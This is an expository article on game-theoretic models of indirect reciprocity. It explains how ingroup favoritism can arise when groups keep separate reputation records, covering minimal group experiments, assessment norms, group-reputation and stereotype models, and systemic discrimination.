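# Whether ingroup favoritism can emerge from reputation-based decisions alone

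## Helping, reputation and the puzzle of ingroup favoritism

Ingroup favoritism is the tendency to help members of one's own group (the ingroup) more than members of other groups (the outgroup). Psychologists usually explain it by people's feelings or beliefs about groups, such as loyalty to their own or mistrust of others. Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of which behaviors spread when people copy the most successful ones. Work in this field has raised the possibility that the same gap in helping could appear even among people who ignore group membership and consider only whether a person's reputation is good or bad.

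Ingroup favoritism appears in mathematical models, provided that each group keeps its own record of who is good and who is bad, the record-keepers sometimes make mistakes, and they judge a donor partly by the reputation of the person the donor helped or refused. Researchers disagree about how much of real people's favoritism this explains.

One reason for doubt is that the mechanism in the basic model differs from the one in psychological experiments. Nakamura and Masuda (2012) pointed this out when they set out the model in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*. Participants in the experiments see a sign of the other person's group and act on it, while donors in the model do not consider group identity.

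### Favoritism between strangers in the laboratory

The models measure favoritism as ingroup bias (ρ), the rate at which people help insiders minus the rate at which they help outsiders. Someone who helps 90 of 100 insiders and 60 of 100 outsiders has a bias of 0.3, and so does someone who helps 35 and 5 of each. This measure doesn't capture motive, and a person can show a large bias while helping outsiders most of the time.

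The best-known evidence that people show such a bias comes from the minimal group experiments, which the social psychologist Henri Tajfel began around 1970. He wanted to know whether discrimination requires a history of conflict or whether simply dividing people into groups is enough. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the procedure. Tajfel and his colleagues asked 14- and 15-year-olds to estimate the number of dots on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each participant privately which group he or she belonged to, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group. The participants believed their answers had determined their group, but the assignment was random. Nobody knew who else was in which group.

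Each participant then divided money between anonymous others, knowing only a code number and a group label for each. The choices came in matrices, which are tables of paired amounts. In an invented example, one pair might give 13 to an insider and 13 to an outsider, and another might give 9 to the insider and 5 to the outsider. The first pair is better for both people, but the second puts the insider ahead. Participants could not give themselves money, so they had nothing to gain directly. They still consistently favored their own group, even when this reduced the total that the two recipients got. Tajfel's *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970) concluded that merely dividing people into groups seemed to be enough to trigger discrimination.

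The effect extends beyond schoolchildren of that period. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, sorted 1,850 people into teams using a color-identification task. Each participant then made 58 choices between a selfish option and one that gave up a little of their own earnings to give another person more. The odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times higher when the other person was on the same team. At that ratio, someone who is generous to one outsider in five would be generous to slightly more than one insider in two. The researchers found favoritism in every country, but its size varied a good deal and was larger where governments were less effective. The groups were not quite minimal, because participants had first competed against a member of the other team for a bonus, which may have widened the gap.

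Critics question how well such results carry over to ordinary life. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of social psychology's picture of human nature, objects that the minimal group design removes merit, need, earlier contact and the prospect of a return, which people normally consider when they share something out. Participants usually realize they are in an experiment and may do what they think the experimenter expects. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues add that most of the participants over the decades have been university students in rich countries. These objections give good reason to distrust the size of the laboratory effect as a guide to everyday behavior, but weaker reason to doubt that the effect exists.

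The experiments also leave the cause of ingroup favoritism open. Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, divide the explanations into two families. In one, people prefer that insiders do well because group membership is part of how they see themselves. In the other, bounded generalized reciprocity, people expect insiders, more than outsiders, to return help. Van Lange and Bergmann, in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, put more weight on an intuitive mistrust of outsiders, which bad experiences can later turn into distrust based on evidence. All these accounts assume that people notice which group others belong to and treat that as a reason to help them or not.

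### The donation game and indirect reciprocity

Models of reputation reduce helping to the donation game, in which two people meet once, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can either help, which gives the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to the donor, or do nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, a donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. Suppose everyone acts once as donor and once as recipient in each round. If all of them help, each earns 2 per round, and if all refuse, each earns 0. One person who refuses while the rest help earns 3. Refusing saves the donor 1 whatever the others do, and since the same two people may never meet again, the recipient may have no chance to return the help.

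Under indirect reciprocity, third parties return a donor's help when the recipient does not. People help those who have a good reputation, so a donor who helps today can expect help tomorrow from someone who saw or heard about it. Suppose the donor will be a recipient once before anyone judges her again. Helping lowers her payoff by 1, and being helped raises it by 3, so she benefits overall if a good reputation raises her probability of being helped by more than 1/3. In general, the increase must exceed c/b, where c is the donor's loss from helping and b is the recipient's gain.

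An action rule determines whether a donor helps, given the recipient's reputation. Most models start with three rules: always help (ALLC), never help (ALLD), and help only recipients the donor sees as good (DISC). Donors who follow the third rule are called discriminators because they discriminate between good and bad reputations. They apply the rule in the same way to everybody, regardless of group.

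### Four ways to judge a donor

Discriminators need to know who is good, so the models also need an assessment rule, often called a social norm, that observers use to assign a donor a good or bad reputation based on the donor's act. Four such rules recur in the papers, and they differ only in how observers judge a donor who has met a bad recipient.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
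|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

Image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund introduced in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (1998), is the simplest rule, since the observer needs to know only what the donor did. The other rules also require the observer to know the recipient's reputation. Under stern judging, a donor always has exactly one good move and one bad move, whoever the recipient is. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, who named the rule in *Stern-Judging* (2006), thought this explained its success in their simulations, since nobody is ever stuck in a morally doubtful position and a single right move restores a bad reputation. Under shunning, by contrast, a donor who meets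 a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whatever he does.

The last row of the table matters most, because indirect reciprocity depends on people refusing those who do not help. Otherwise, selfish people would lose nothing. Suppose Ben has just refused a person in good standing, and everyone now sees him as bad. Anna, a discriminator, meets Ben and refuses him. Observers who use image scoring look only at the refusal, so they mark Anna as bad. Carla, another discriminator, then meets Anna, refuses her, and becomes bad too. Anna saved 1 by refusing Ben but lost the 3 that Carla would have given her. Sigmund (2012) makes the same point about conditional cooperators. Punishing a bad player leaves them worse off, because others are less likely to help them until they repair their image by helping the next good recipient. Observers who use simple standing or stern judging avoid this problem by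 separating justified from unjustified refusals, so they would leave Anna in good standing.

The chain can start even without anyone like Ben, because observers make mistakes. Assessment error, written μ, is the small chance that an observer records the opposite of the reputation that the rule prescribes. Suppose μ = 0.01, everyone is a discriminator, and all share a single record in which everyone begins as good. Under image scoring, 99% are good after one round, because observers have wrongly marked 1% as bad. In the next round discriminators refuse to help that 1%. Observers mark most of the refusers as bad and also make new errors, so the share of good people falls to about 98%. It keeps falling toward one half, where errors turn as many bad people good as good people bad. Shunning gives the same decline, since discriminators help only good recipients and refuse only bad ones, and both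 rules judge those two acts the same way. Under simple standing and stern judging, observers approve of both acts, so the share of good people stays at 99% and each mistake disappears the next time the person wrongly marked acts as a donor.

### When a way of behaving can last

A cooperative population can still be easy to exploit, so theorists ask whether a way of behaving is evolutionarily stable. It is stable if, when nearly everyone follows it, the few who do something else earn less, so that nobody gains by copying them. Theorists usually test this by starting with a population of discriminators and adding a few people who always help or who never help.

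With the numbers above, discriminators under image scoring help and receive help half the time, so each earns 1 per round. A lone person who always helps has a good reputation 99% of the time and earns 3 × 0.99 − 1 = 1.97. Others copy her, unconditional helpers become common, and people who never help can then exploit them. *A tale of two defectors*, by Panchanathan and Boyd, concludes more generally that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once errors occur, but a standing rule can.

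Under stern judging, discriminators earn 1.98, people who always help earn about 1.94, and people who never help earn about 0.06. Those who always help earn less than discriminators because observers think worse of them whenever they help someone with a bad reputation. Discriminators also earn the most under simple standing, but only 0.01 more than those who always help.

Stability in this sense covers only what happens once a rule is already common. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, simulated competition among strategies in a population where players form their own opinions. Other researchers had proved simple standing stable, but it seldom took hold in this population because it could hardly ever get started among people who never help.

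### Who shares the record

The calculations so far assume that reputations are public, so everyone agrees on each person's reputation. If Anna thinks Ben is bad, so does Carla. When reputations are private, each person has their own opinion of everyone else, and these opinions can differ because people see different things or make different mistakes about the same thing.

Disagreement about reputations is especially damaging when observers care whom a donor refused. Suppose Anna refuses Ben because she thinks he is bad. Carla thinks Ben is good, so she sees the refusal as selfish and marks Anna as bad. Other people who think well of Anna will then disapprove when Carla refuses her. According to *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024), people in models with private opinions usually see more and more unjustified behavior, reputations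 decay, and cooperation eventually collapses. But Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024) found in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* that cooperation can survive if people combine several observations of a person before judging, and tolerate some bad acts.

Real communities probably fall between these extremes. People meet members of their own group more often than outsiders, so gossip travels more easily within a group than between groups. A model can represent this by making reputations public within a group and private between groups, so that each group's members share one record that outsiders never see. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that donors who ignore group membership show favoritism under this arrangement but under neither extreme.

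### Why favoritism should not last

Favoritism is a puzzle for theories of cooperation because two other ways of behaving seem to do better. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and the ingroup interaction rate θ, the probability that a donor and a recipient belong to the same group, is one half. We still assume that b = 3 and c = 1, and that everyone acts once as donor and once as recipient in each round. If everyone helps everybody, each person earns 2 per round. If everyone helps only members of their own group, each person loses 1 half the time and gains 3 half the time, for an average of 1 per round. Favoritism therefore halves everyone's payoff.

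Favoritism also earns less than pure selfishness. A person who never helps, living among favoritists who help any insider whatever his record, still receives 3 in half of the rounds and gives up nothing, so he averages 1.5 per round against their 1. In general the favoritist earns θ(b − c) and the defector earns θb, so the defector is ahead by θc, the average cost of the help he doesn't give. If people copy whichever strategy earns more, favoritism should give way to general refusal to help.

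Reputation can limit defection, because discriminators stop helping defectors once they see them as bad. But it makes ingroup favoritism harder to explain. If a good reputation brings help, people have reason to earn one by helping outsiders too, and the two groups would then recover the benefits lost to favoritism.

Theorists have found other ways to make favoritism last. In some models, visible marks, or tags, go along with a disposition to help, so people who favor their own kind are in effect favoring other helpers. Other models rely on conflict between groups. Nakamura and Masuda regard the tag models as complicated, and note that conflict between groups could sustain cooperation by itself. Masuda had earlier obtained stable favoritism from reputation in a model where people judged insiders and outsiders by different rules. Observers might, for example, approve of help given to an insider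 but disapprove of the same help given to an outsider. This double standard makes favoritism last, but it builds the preference for insiders into the rules from the start. The remaining case, where everyone follows a single standard, requires a precise definition of what it means for donors and observers to treat insiders and outsiders alike.

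## What it means for donors to have no explicit bias

Ingroup bias (ρ) measures an outcome, and the same level of bias can have different causes. A donor may follow a rule that mentions groups, such as "help insiders only". She may care more about insiders' welfare, which is a preference, or expect outsiders to behave badly, which is a belief. Or she may have no such rule, preference or belief, but have heard worse things about the particular outsiders she meets.

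Experimenters try to separate preferences from beliefs through their choice of game. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. Everett and colleagues point out that the person dividing the money can expect nothing in return, so favoritism should mainly reflect preferences. Donors in evolutionary models have no feelings or expectations beyond the rules they follow, so explicit bias in a model means a rule whose result depends on group membership. A modeler can check for such a rule by changing one person's group, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether anyone acts or judges differently.

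Economists apply much the same test to employers and doctors. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) defines direct discrimination as treating two people differently because of their group when the decision-maker has the same information about both. Total discrimination is any difference in treatment between equally qualified members of two groups. The two can favor different groups. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a doctor with two identical files is slightly more likely to recommend cancer screening for the Black patient than for the white one. But among patients who have cancer, the doctor recommends screening much more often for white patients, partly because nurses record white patients' histories in more serious language and partly because Black patients often know less about illness in their families.

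### Where group membership can enter a model

Models of reputation have at least five places where group membership can make a difference.

| Where it enters | Example | Explicit bias? |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's action rule | Donors help good insiders and refuse all outsiders | Yes |
| The observer's assessment rule | Observers approve of help for insiders and condemn the same help for outsiders | Yes |
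| The reputation consulted | Donors look up each insider individually but judge every outsider by one group reputation | Yes, in what donors perceive |
| Who hears whose gossip | Each group keeps a record that other groups never see | No |
| Who meets whom | People meet insiders more often than outsiders | No |

The first two rows are straightforward, since a change of group changes what a donor does or what an observer concludes. Group reputation is less clear-cut, because a donor who uses it can still follow the single rule "help the good". The shortcut also need not favor anyone, since a group's reputation may be better than some of its members deserve. In Masuda's model (*Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, 2012), favoritism was stable only when observers also used a double standard. Using group reputation still fails the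 test above, because donors would judge a person who changed groups by a different reputation.

Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism*, show how much this kind of perception can matter even without gossip. They simulated 1,000 people who each played repeatedly with 10 neighbors. Helping lowered a person's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 3. Each person estimated from experience how likely a partner was to cooperate, both when she cooperated and when she did not, and cooperated if the difference was large enough to make up for her loss. When people kept separate estimates for every partner, about 84% of choices were cooperative and group made no difference. When they instead kept a single estimate for all members of the other group, cooperation between the groups broke down while cooperation within them survived. One outsider's defection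 lowered a person's opinion of all outsiders, so she stopped cooperating with innocent ones, who retaliated against her whole group. Everyone used the same learning and decision rules, but they could tell apart only members of their own group.

Most models of stereotyping attach a shared impression to a group label fixed in advance. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) instead attaches it to everyone who uses the same strategy, so no group label is needed.

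The last two rows of the table pass the test. In Nakamura and Masuda's model, a donor consults her own group's record for both insiders and outsiders, and she responds to a given entry in the same way for both. Group membership affects what the record contains and whom she meets, but she doesn't use it to decide whether to help.

### Models in which donors see a tag

A different family of models gives each person a visible tag and lets donors act on it. In the best-known example, Hammond and Axelrod's *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), simulated agents live on a grid, carry one of four colors, and can help or refuse each neighbor. Each agent inherits one rule for neighbors of its own color and another for the rest, which makes four possible strategies: help all, help none, help only one's own color, or help only other colors. Agents who receive more help have more offspring, who settle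 next to their parents and usually inherit their color and strategy. Agents who helped only their own color came to dominate. Since relatives live close together, a neighbor of the same color is often kin with the same strategy, so color is a fairly good guide to who will help.

Hammond and Axelrod argued that favoritism, combined with local interaction, lets groups sustain cooperation. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* challenges this by reporting that cooperation in the simulation rises further without groups, which suggests that living near relatives accounts for most of the cooperation. The findings are also sensitive to the assumptions about geography.

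Fu, Tarnita and colleagues, in *Evolution of in-group favoritism* (2012), allow a wider range of behavior by giving each person a probability p of helping insiders and a probability q of helping outsiders. Someone with p = q = 1 helps everybody, and someone with p = 1 and q = 0 helps only insiders. People copy both the strategy and the group of those who do well, with occasional mistakes, so groups grow, shrink and sometimes empty. The model has no war between groups and no reputation.

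Selection in this model depends on K, a number calculated from the ratio of benefit to cost, the number of groups, and how often people make mistakes in copying a strategy or a group. When K is positive, selection most favors helping only insiders. When K is negative, it most favors helping nobody, although people still help insiders somewhat more than outsiders on average as long as K is above −1. Below −1, they help outsiders more, because helping lowers a person's payoff and most meetings take place within groups, so helping insiders lowers it more. Favoritism does best when people change groups at a moderate rate. If they hardly ever move, everyone ends up in one group and selfish people exploit it. If they move constantly, a person's group no longer indicates how he behaves.

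Fu and colleagues criticize earlier tag models for assuming that people never help outsiders. Their own agents can treat everyone alike, so any bias has to evolve. The bias that evolves is still explicit, because agents whose p and q differ see the recipient's group and act on it. They couldn't do this if the tags were hidden. Nakamura and Masuda's donors never look at the tags, so hiding them would make no difference to these donors, provided that gossip still stayed within each group. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) makes the same distinction between models whose agents respond only to reputation and its own, in which group identity also matters.

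### From equal rules to unequal help

The case for favoritism without explicit bias rests on five premises:

1. Donors' action rules ignore group membership.
2. Observers' assessment rules ignore group membership.
3. Members of a group share reputations with each other but not with other groups.
4. Each group makes its own errors, independently of the others.
5. Observers judge an act partly by the recipient's reputation.

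The conclusion is that insiders receive more help than outsiders.

Ingroup favoritism might still emerge because the two groups can disagree about someone's reputation. Suppose again that Anna refuses to help Ben, this time because her group's record lists him as bad. Her group judges her by the same record, so it approves of the refusal unless it makes a new error. If the other group's record lists Ben as good, because one of the groups once made a mistake about him, that group marks Anna as bad. Anna's group therefore tends to think better of her than the other group does, and discriminators help the people they think well of. Nakamura and Masuda derived the size of this gap under simple standing and stern judging.

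Without the premises about action rules and assessment rules, a gap can still appear, but it needs no special explanation. Donors who can see group membership might refuse outsiders simply for being outsiders. They might also help outsiders regardless of reputation, which could cancel or reverse the gap. The other three premises produce the result, and these two make it surprising.

Suppose first that all groups share one record. Donors in both groups then see the same reputation for each person, and since everyone follows the same rules, insiders and outsiders are equally likely to have a good reputation. In *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation*, Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) study a public institution that keeps such a record. Without the institution, everyone judges privately, selfishness takes over and people earn nothing. With it, they earn 1.98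 per round under stern judging, as calculated earlier, so they would rationally pay a tax of up to that amount.

The gap also disappears if people share no opinions, even within their own group. Under stern judging with fully private opinions, each person looks good to half the population whatever he does. Insiders have no advantage, and a defector looks as good as anyone else. This fits Kawakatsu and colleagues' finding that favoritism appears only between the two extremes.

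Groups can come to disagree about a person's reputation when their observers make independent errors. If the groups started with identical records and observers made no mistakes, or every group made the same mistakes, the records would stay identical. A donor who fails to help by accident does not make the records differ either, because every group sees the same refusal. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) adds another source of disagreement by letting each group judge a person by a different act.

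The calculations also show why it matters that observers consider the recipient. They assume two equal groups made up entirely of discriminators, a 2% chance that a group records the wrong reputation, and a 2% chance that a donor who means to help fails to do so. Under stern judging, a group sees 97% of its own members as good but only 47% of the other group's. Under simple standing, the figures are 96% and 90%. Under image scoring, which ignores the recipient, both are 34%. The groups still disagree about many individuals under image scoring, but Anna's own group gives her no credit for refusing someone it considers bad.

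The argument also assumes that enough donors are discriminators and that observers generally approve of what discriminators do. The first assumption matters because people who help everyone or no one treat both groups alike. Shunning takes the recipient into account but doesn't meet the second. In the same calculations, observers who use it see only 6% of insiders and 2% of outsiders as good, so few people in either group get help and the gap between the groups is only four percentage points.

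### Three hard cases

Suppose a donor relies entirely on his own group's gossip. If outsiders' gossip never reaches him, he has no explicit bias, because he uses the same record for everybody he might help. If he hears it but ignores it because of who is speaking, he is using group membership to decide whom to believe, which is an explicit bias toward sources, though still not toward recipients. The equations are the same in both cases, since only the record he ends up with affects what he does. A real population that behaved exactly as the model predicts might therefore contain either kind of donor.

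Suppose that observers in every group follow the rule that helping someone from another group is bad. Their bias is explicit, because their judgment of an act depends on the recipient's group. Observers apply a single standard only if they share a rule and that rule ignores group membership. The donors in this example may have no bias. They help anyone with a good reputation and lose their own good reputation when that person is from another group, so a researcher who examined only the donors would miss the observers' bias.

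People who meet insiders more often are not, for that reason alone, explicitly biased. Suppose a donor meets 80 insiders and 20 outsiders and helps 90% of each. She helps 72 insiders and 18 outsiders, but ρ is zero because it measures help per meeting. Kessinger and colleagues call this pattern insularity and describe it as weaker than ingroup favoritism, since insular people have no inherent tendency to cooperate more with insiders. Someone who chooses to spend time with insiders has a preference about company rather than help. Insularity can still affect favoritism indirectly, because observers more often see an insular person dealing with insiders, and this changes the reputation they give her.

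### Is divided information a hidden bias?

Even if every rule ignores group membership, the modeler has drawn a boundary between groups that gossip does not cross. This is arguably not a bias, since nobody in the model treats or judges anyone differently because of their group. If Ben joined another group and his entry in Anna's record stayed the same, Anna would treat him as before. The boundary is also symmetrical, since neither group hears the other's gossip.

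The argument for calling this favoritism a bias is based on how it affects recipients. Everyone in Nakamura and Masuda's basic model follows the same action rule, so no one deserves help more than anyone else, but outsiders get less. Bohren and colleagues call this kind of disparity systemic discrimination, meaning that equally qualified people fare differently because the information about them differs by group. They cite *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. The company applied the requirement to everyone, but unequal schooling meant that it kept out many capable Black workers, and the Court found it discriminatory.

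Whether the model contains discrimination therefore depends on what "equally qualified" means. If it means having the same reputation in the donor's record, there is none. If it means having behaved by the same rule, the whole gap is discrimination, and all of it is systemic. Under stern judging, that gap is 50 percentage points in Kessinger and colleagues' calculations. The comparison with *Griggs* is limited, though, because unequal schooling came partly from discrimination elsewhere, whereas the gap in the model can arise without discrimination anywhere.

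An experiment by Bohren and colleagues suggests that donors might not fully allow for the gap even if they knew how it arose. The researchers randomly divided workers into two groups and had them complete tasks. Other participants, the recommenders, predicted each worker's performance from a signal that the researchers had skewed upward for one group and downward for the other. Evaluators then made their own predictions from the recommendations. When participants had no way to allow for the skew, they passed it on, producing large gaps. When participants knew exactly how the signal worked, recommenders corrected only part of the skew, and evaluators made no statistically significant correction.

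The reason for the boundary matters too. Montrey and Shultz count it as an extra assumption that earlier models needed to produce favoritism, while Nakamura and Masuda justify it on the grounds that gossip flows more easily within groups. If distance or language keeps the groups apart, the model may explain favoritism without any bias, but if people avoid talking to outsiders or refuse to believe them, it explains how that bias leads to favoritism.

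Researchers can separate biased rules from unequal information by holding the information fixed and changing only the group. Bohren and colleagues did this with hiring managers, who rated three sets of résumés. One set had typically white names, and another had typically Black names with comparable work experience. The third had Black names and the lower level of experience that an earlier study of hiring discrimination would predict. Managers rated the third set about a fifth of a standard deviation lower than the set with white names, but with comparable experience, the names made only a small and statistically insignificant difference. A similar experiment on helping would show donors insiders and outsiders with identical reputations. If donors still helped insiders more, the gap would come from how they treat groups, not from what they had heard.

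## Models in which a whole group carries one reputation

A donor who knows nothing about an outsider's past may still act on an opinion of the outsider's group. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own, which psychologists call outgroup homogeneity. A football supporter may know which fellow supporters are generous but think of the rival club's supporters as all much the same. This could plausibly cause ingroup favoritism, because a few people's bad behavior would damage their whole group's reputation among outsiders, while members of the group would still judge each other individually.

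*Measuring the Measures* (Boldry, Gaertner and Quinn, 2007) combined 173 samples with 12,078 participants and found a small but reliable tendency for people to see the outgroup as more uniform than their own group. The tendency was weaker in minimal groups than in other groups. It also depended on the measure and on the groups' relative status, and in some cases people saw their own group as the more uniform one. Several of the models below assume much more than this evidence supports, because their donors cannot tell one outsider from another at all.

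### One score for each outgroup

Masuda's *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* builds outgroup homogeneity into a model of indirect reciprocity. The population has infinitely many groups, each infinitely large. In each round, a donor and a recipient are drawn at random, and they belong to the same group with probability θ. The donor considers the recipient's own reputation if they share a group, and otherwise the reputation of the recipient's group, which is either good or bad and is the same for everyone outside that group.

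Observers judge the donor afterwards, and the rule they use can depend on whether they and the recipient belong to the donor's group. The names in the table are shorthand for these rules, which Masuda calls subnorms.

| | Observer from the donor's own group | Observer from another group |
|---|---|---|
| Donor met an insider | Updates the donor's personal reputation by the home rule | Makes no judgment |
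| Donor met an outsider | Updates the donor's personal reputation by the away rule | Updates the reputation of the donor's whole group by the outside rule |

If Anna refuses to help Ben, who comes from another group, her own group revises its opinion of Anna, while that single act is enough for other groups to revise their opinion of everyone in her group. Other groups ignore how Anna treats a member of her own group, because they don't know that member's personal reputation and so cannot tell whether a refusal was justified. Masuda also tried a version in which they do judge such acts, with roughly the same results. As before, observers make assessment errors with probability μ.

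The home, away and outside rules may be identical, or they may differ and create a double standard in judgment. Donors may also use different action rules toward insiders and outsiders. Researchers can remove these explicit biases one at a time to see which are necessary for favoritism.

### Searching every combination

Masuda considered four action rules: always help, never help, help only the good, and help only the bad. Players use one rule for insiders and one for outsiders, which gives 16 combinations. There are also 16 possible assessment rules, because each rule marks four situations as good or bad (a donor helps or refuses, and the recipient is good or bad). A social norm for the whole population consists of one assessment rule for each of the home, away and outside slots, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 norms. Masuda tested all 65,536 pairings of an action-rule combination with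 a norm.

A pair passed the first test if no lone person could gain by switching to another action rule. Universal refusal passes under every norm, since nobody gains by helping people who never help, but it gives everyone a payoff of zero. Among the pairs with a positive payoff, 588 passed, all on the condition that bθ > c.

Cooperation requires bθ > c because one person has almost no effect on a very large group's reputation. Outsiders treat Anna according to that reputation, so they help her just as often whether she is generous or selfish. Only insiders respond to her personal record, and she meets them with probability θ. If she stops helping altogether, she saves c per round but loses the insiders' help, worth bθ. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation holds only if people meet insiders more than a third of the time.

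The second test was whether a whole group could gain by behaving differently. For example, a group whose members refused to help any outsiders might prosper in a generous population if the outside rule never lowered its reputation. Of the 588 pairs, 440 were stable against groups that adopted a different action rule. In 270 of these, insiders also always helped each other when errors were rare. These 270 pairs fall into three kinds.

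| Outcome | Help for insiders | Help for outsiders | Payoff per round if b = 3, c = 1, θ = 1/2 | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | Always | Always | 2 | 18 |
| Partial ingroup favoritism | Always | Half the time | 1.5 | 12 |
| Perfect ingroup favoritism | Always | Never | 1 | 240 |

A stricter version of the test exposed the residents to immigrant groups with their own norms as well as their own behavior. Of the 140 pairs that remained, 128 had perfect favoritism, 8 had full cooperation and 4 had partial favoritism.

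Perfect favoritism accounts for most of the surviving pairs, but it is not necessarily the most likely outcome. Donors who refuse every outsider don't use group reputations, so many outside rules are compatible with their behavior, and each one adds to the count. Masuda checked only whether each population would last once established, and did not model how it might arise.

Under any one norm, at most one action rule with a positive payoff is stable, so full cooperation and favoritism cannot both be stable under the same norm. Masuda concluded from this that there is little point in urging favoritists to help outsiders until their group changes how it judges its members. While the group approves of refusing outsiders, a member who helps one lowers their own payoff without gaining a better reputation in the group.

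### Why a single standard leaves no favoritism

When the home, away and outside rules must all be the same, full cooperation is the only one of the three outcomes that remains possible, and the shared rule has to be simple standing or stern judging. This holds under both versions of the group test.

Perfect favoritism fails when the away rule is the same as the home rule. Insiders reliably help each other only if the home rule is simple standing, stern judging or shunning, and all three condemn a donor who refuses a good recipient. If Anna's group also applies that rule to her dealings with outsiders, she gets a bad reputation whenever she refuses someone from a group in good standing, and insiders then refuse her. Helping the outsider would have reduced her payoff by c, but she would have kept receiving help worth bθ, which is greater than c. Discriminators, who help outsiders from good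 groups, therefore get higher payoffs than favoritists and replace them. Even if nearly all groups had bad reputations, errors would occasionally give one a good reputation, and discriminators would then do better than favoritists.

Partial favoritism is subtler, since donors already follow the rule "help the good" toward everyone. They help only half of outsiders because half of all groups have a bad reputation. This happens when the outside rule is image scoring or shunning, both of which disapprove when a donor refuses a member of a bad group. A group that meets a disgraced group and refuses it then falls into disgrace too. If g is the share of groups with a good reputation, a donor's group ends up good either because the recipient's group was good and the observer made no error, or because the recipient's group was bad and the observer did make one:

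g = g(1 − μ) + (1 − g)μ

The only solution is g = 1/2 for any nonzero μ, however small. Individuals do better because the away rule in these cases is simple standing or stern judging, so Anna's own group approves when she refuses to help an outgroup with a bad reputation.

That difference disappears if the outside rule is also simple standing or stern judging. A group then keeps its good reputation when one of its members refuses to help someone from a bad group, and the share of good groups is 1 − μ. With μ = 0.01, 99% of groups and 99% of individuals have a good reputation, so donors help 99% of insiders and 99% of outsiders, and the ingroup bias ρ is zero.

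If everyone uses shunning for everything, half of individuals and half of groups end up with bad reputations. This outcome can also be stable when bθ > c and people meet insiders less than half the time. It falls outside Masuda's three kinds of outcome because insiders don't always help each other. Donors help half of insiders and half of outsiders, so cooperation is poor but there is no favoritism.

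Making only two of the rules equal isn't enough to rule out favoritism. If the home and away rules match, perfect favoritism disappears, but partial favoritism can last if outsiders judge by image scoring or shunning. If the away and outside rules match, partial favoritism disappears, but perfect favoritism can last if both rules count refusing help to any outsider as good.

A group-level score therefore does not create favoritism by itself in this model. The donor and observer always use the same score for a recipient, whether it is personal or collective, so the observer never mistakes a justified refusal for a selfish one. An innocent person sometimes suffers because someone else in the group has just behaved badly, but this happens equally in every group. In Nakamura and Masuda's model, by contrast, the donor and observer can disagree because each group keeps its own record.

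*Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* reports that cooperation stays high when observers judge encounters between insiders by stern judging or simple standing, even if they judge encounters with outsiders by image scoring.

Masuda's model assumes infinitely many groups, so an observer almost never comes from the recipient's group. The model therefore cannot represent the partiality toward victims seen in an experiment in Papua New Guinea, which Masuda discusses, where people punished more heavily when the victim belonged to their own group.

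### When stereotypes raise cooperation and when they lower it

Donors in Masuda's model must use group reputations, but only for outsiders. Kawakatsu and colleagues relaxed both assumptions. Their model has two groups of equal size, and a discriminator judges any recipient, insider or outsider, by a stereotype with probability p and by personal reputation otherwise. To form a stereotype, an observer judges one randomly chosen member and extends that judgment to the whole group. The stereotype can be favorable, and it changes with behavior. Stereotypes and personal reputations can each be private, shared within groups or public, which gives nine combinations.

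Stereotypes are less accurate than personal reputations, but accuracy matters less for cooperation than agreement does. Discriminators cooperate most when everyone relies on whichever kind of information is more widely shared. Suppose personal reputations are private and stereotypes are public, observers use stern judging, and assessment errors and failed attempts to help each occur 2% of the time. According to Kawakatsu and colleagues' equations, donors who use only personal reputations then help 49% of the time, while donors who use only stereotypes help 94% of the time. The figures swap if personal reputations are public and stereotypes private. Mixing the two generally produces less cooperation than using only the more widely shared kind, since a donor may act on a stereotype while the observer judges the act by the recipient's personal record.

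No favoritism appeared when everyone relied on public stereotypes. This agrees with Masuda's result for a single standard, even though the two models form group reputations differently.

The strategy that is best for the population does not always spread. Kawakatsu and colleagues assumed that looking up a personal reputation reduces the donor's payoff by a small amount, η, while using a stereotype does not. A donor who stereotypes saves η but sometimes helps someone others consider bad or refuses someone they consider good, which damages the donor's own reputation. Stereotyping spreads when η is high, when the benefit of help is small relative to what the donor gives up, or when errors are common enough to make personal reputations unreliable.

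Stereotyping can also be hard to eliminate, because the more people stereotype, the less anyone's personal reputation matters, and the less a stereotyper loses by being careless with his own. Under public or groupwise personal reputations, a population that starts out stereotyping can continue at values of the cost η where a population that started with personal reputations would keep using them. In one case with b = 3, c = 1 and all information public, donors still use stereotypes about 85% of the time when η is near 0.35, but stereotyping drops abruptly to zero if η falls just below that level.

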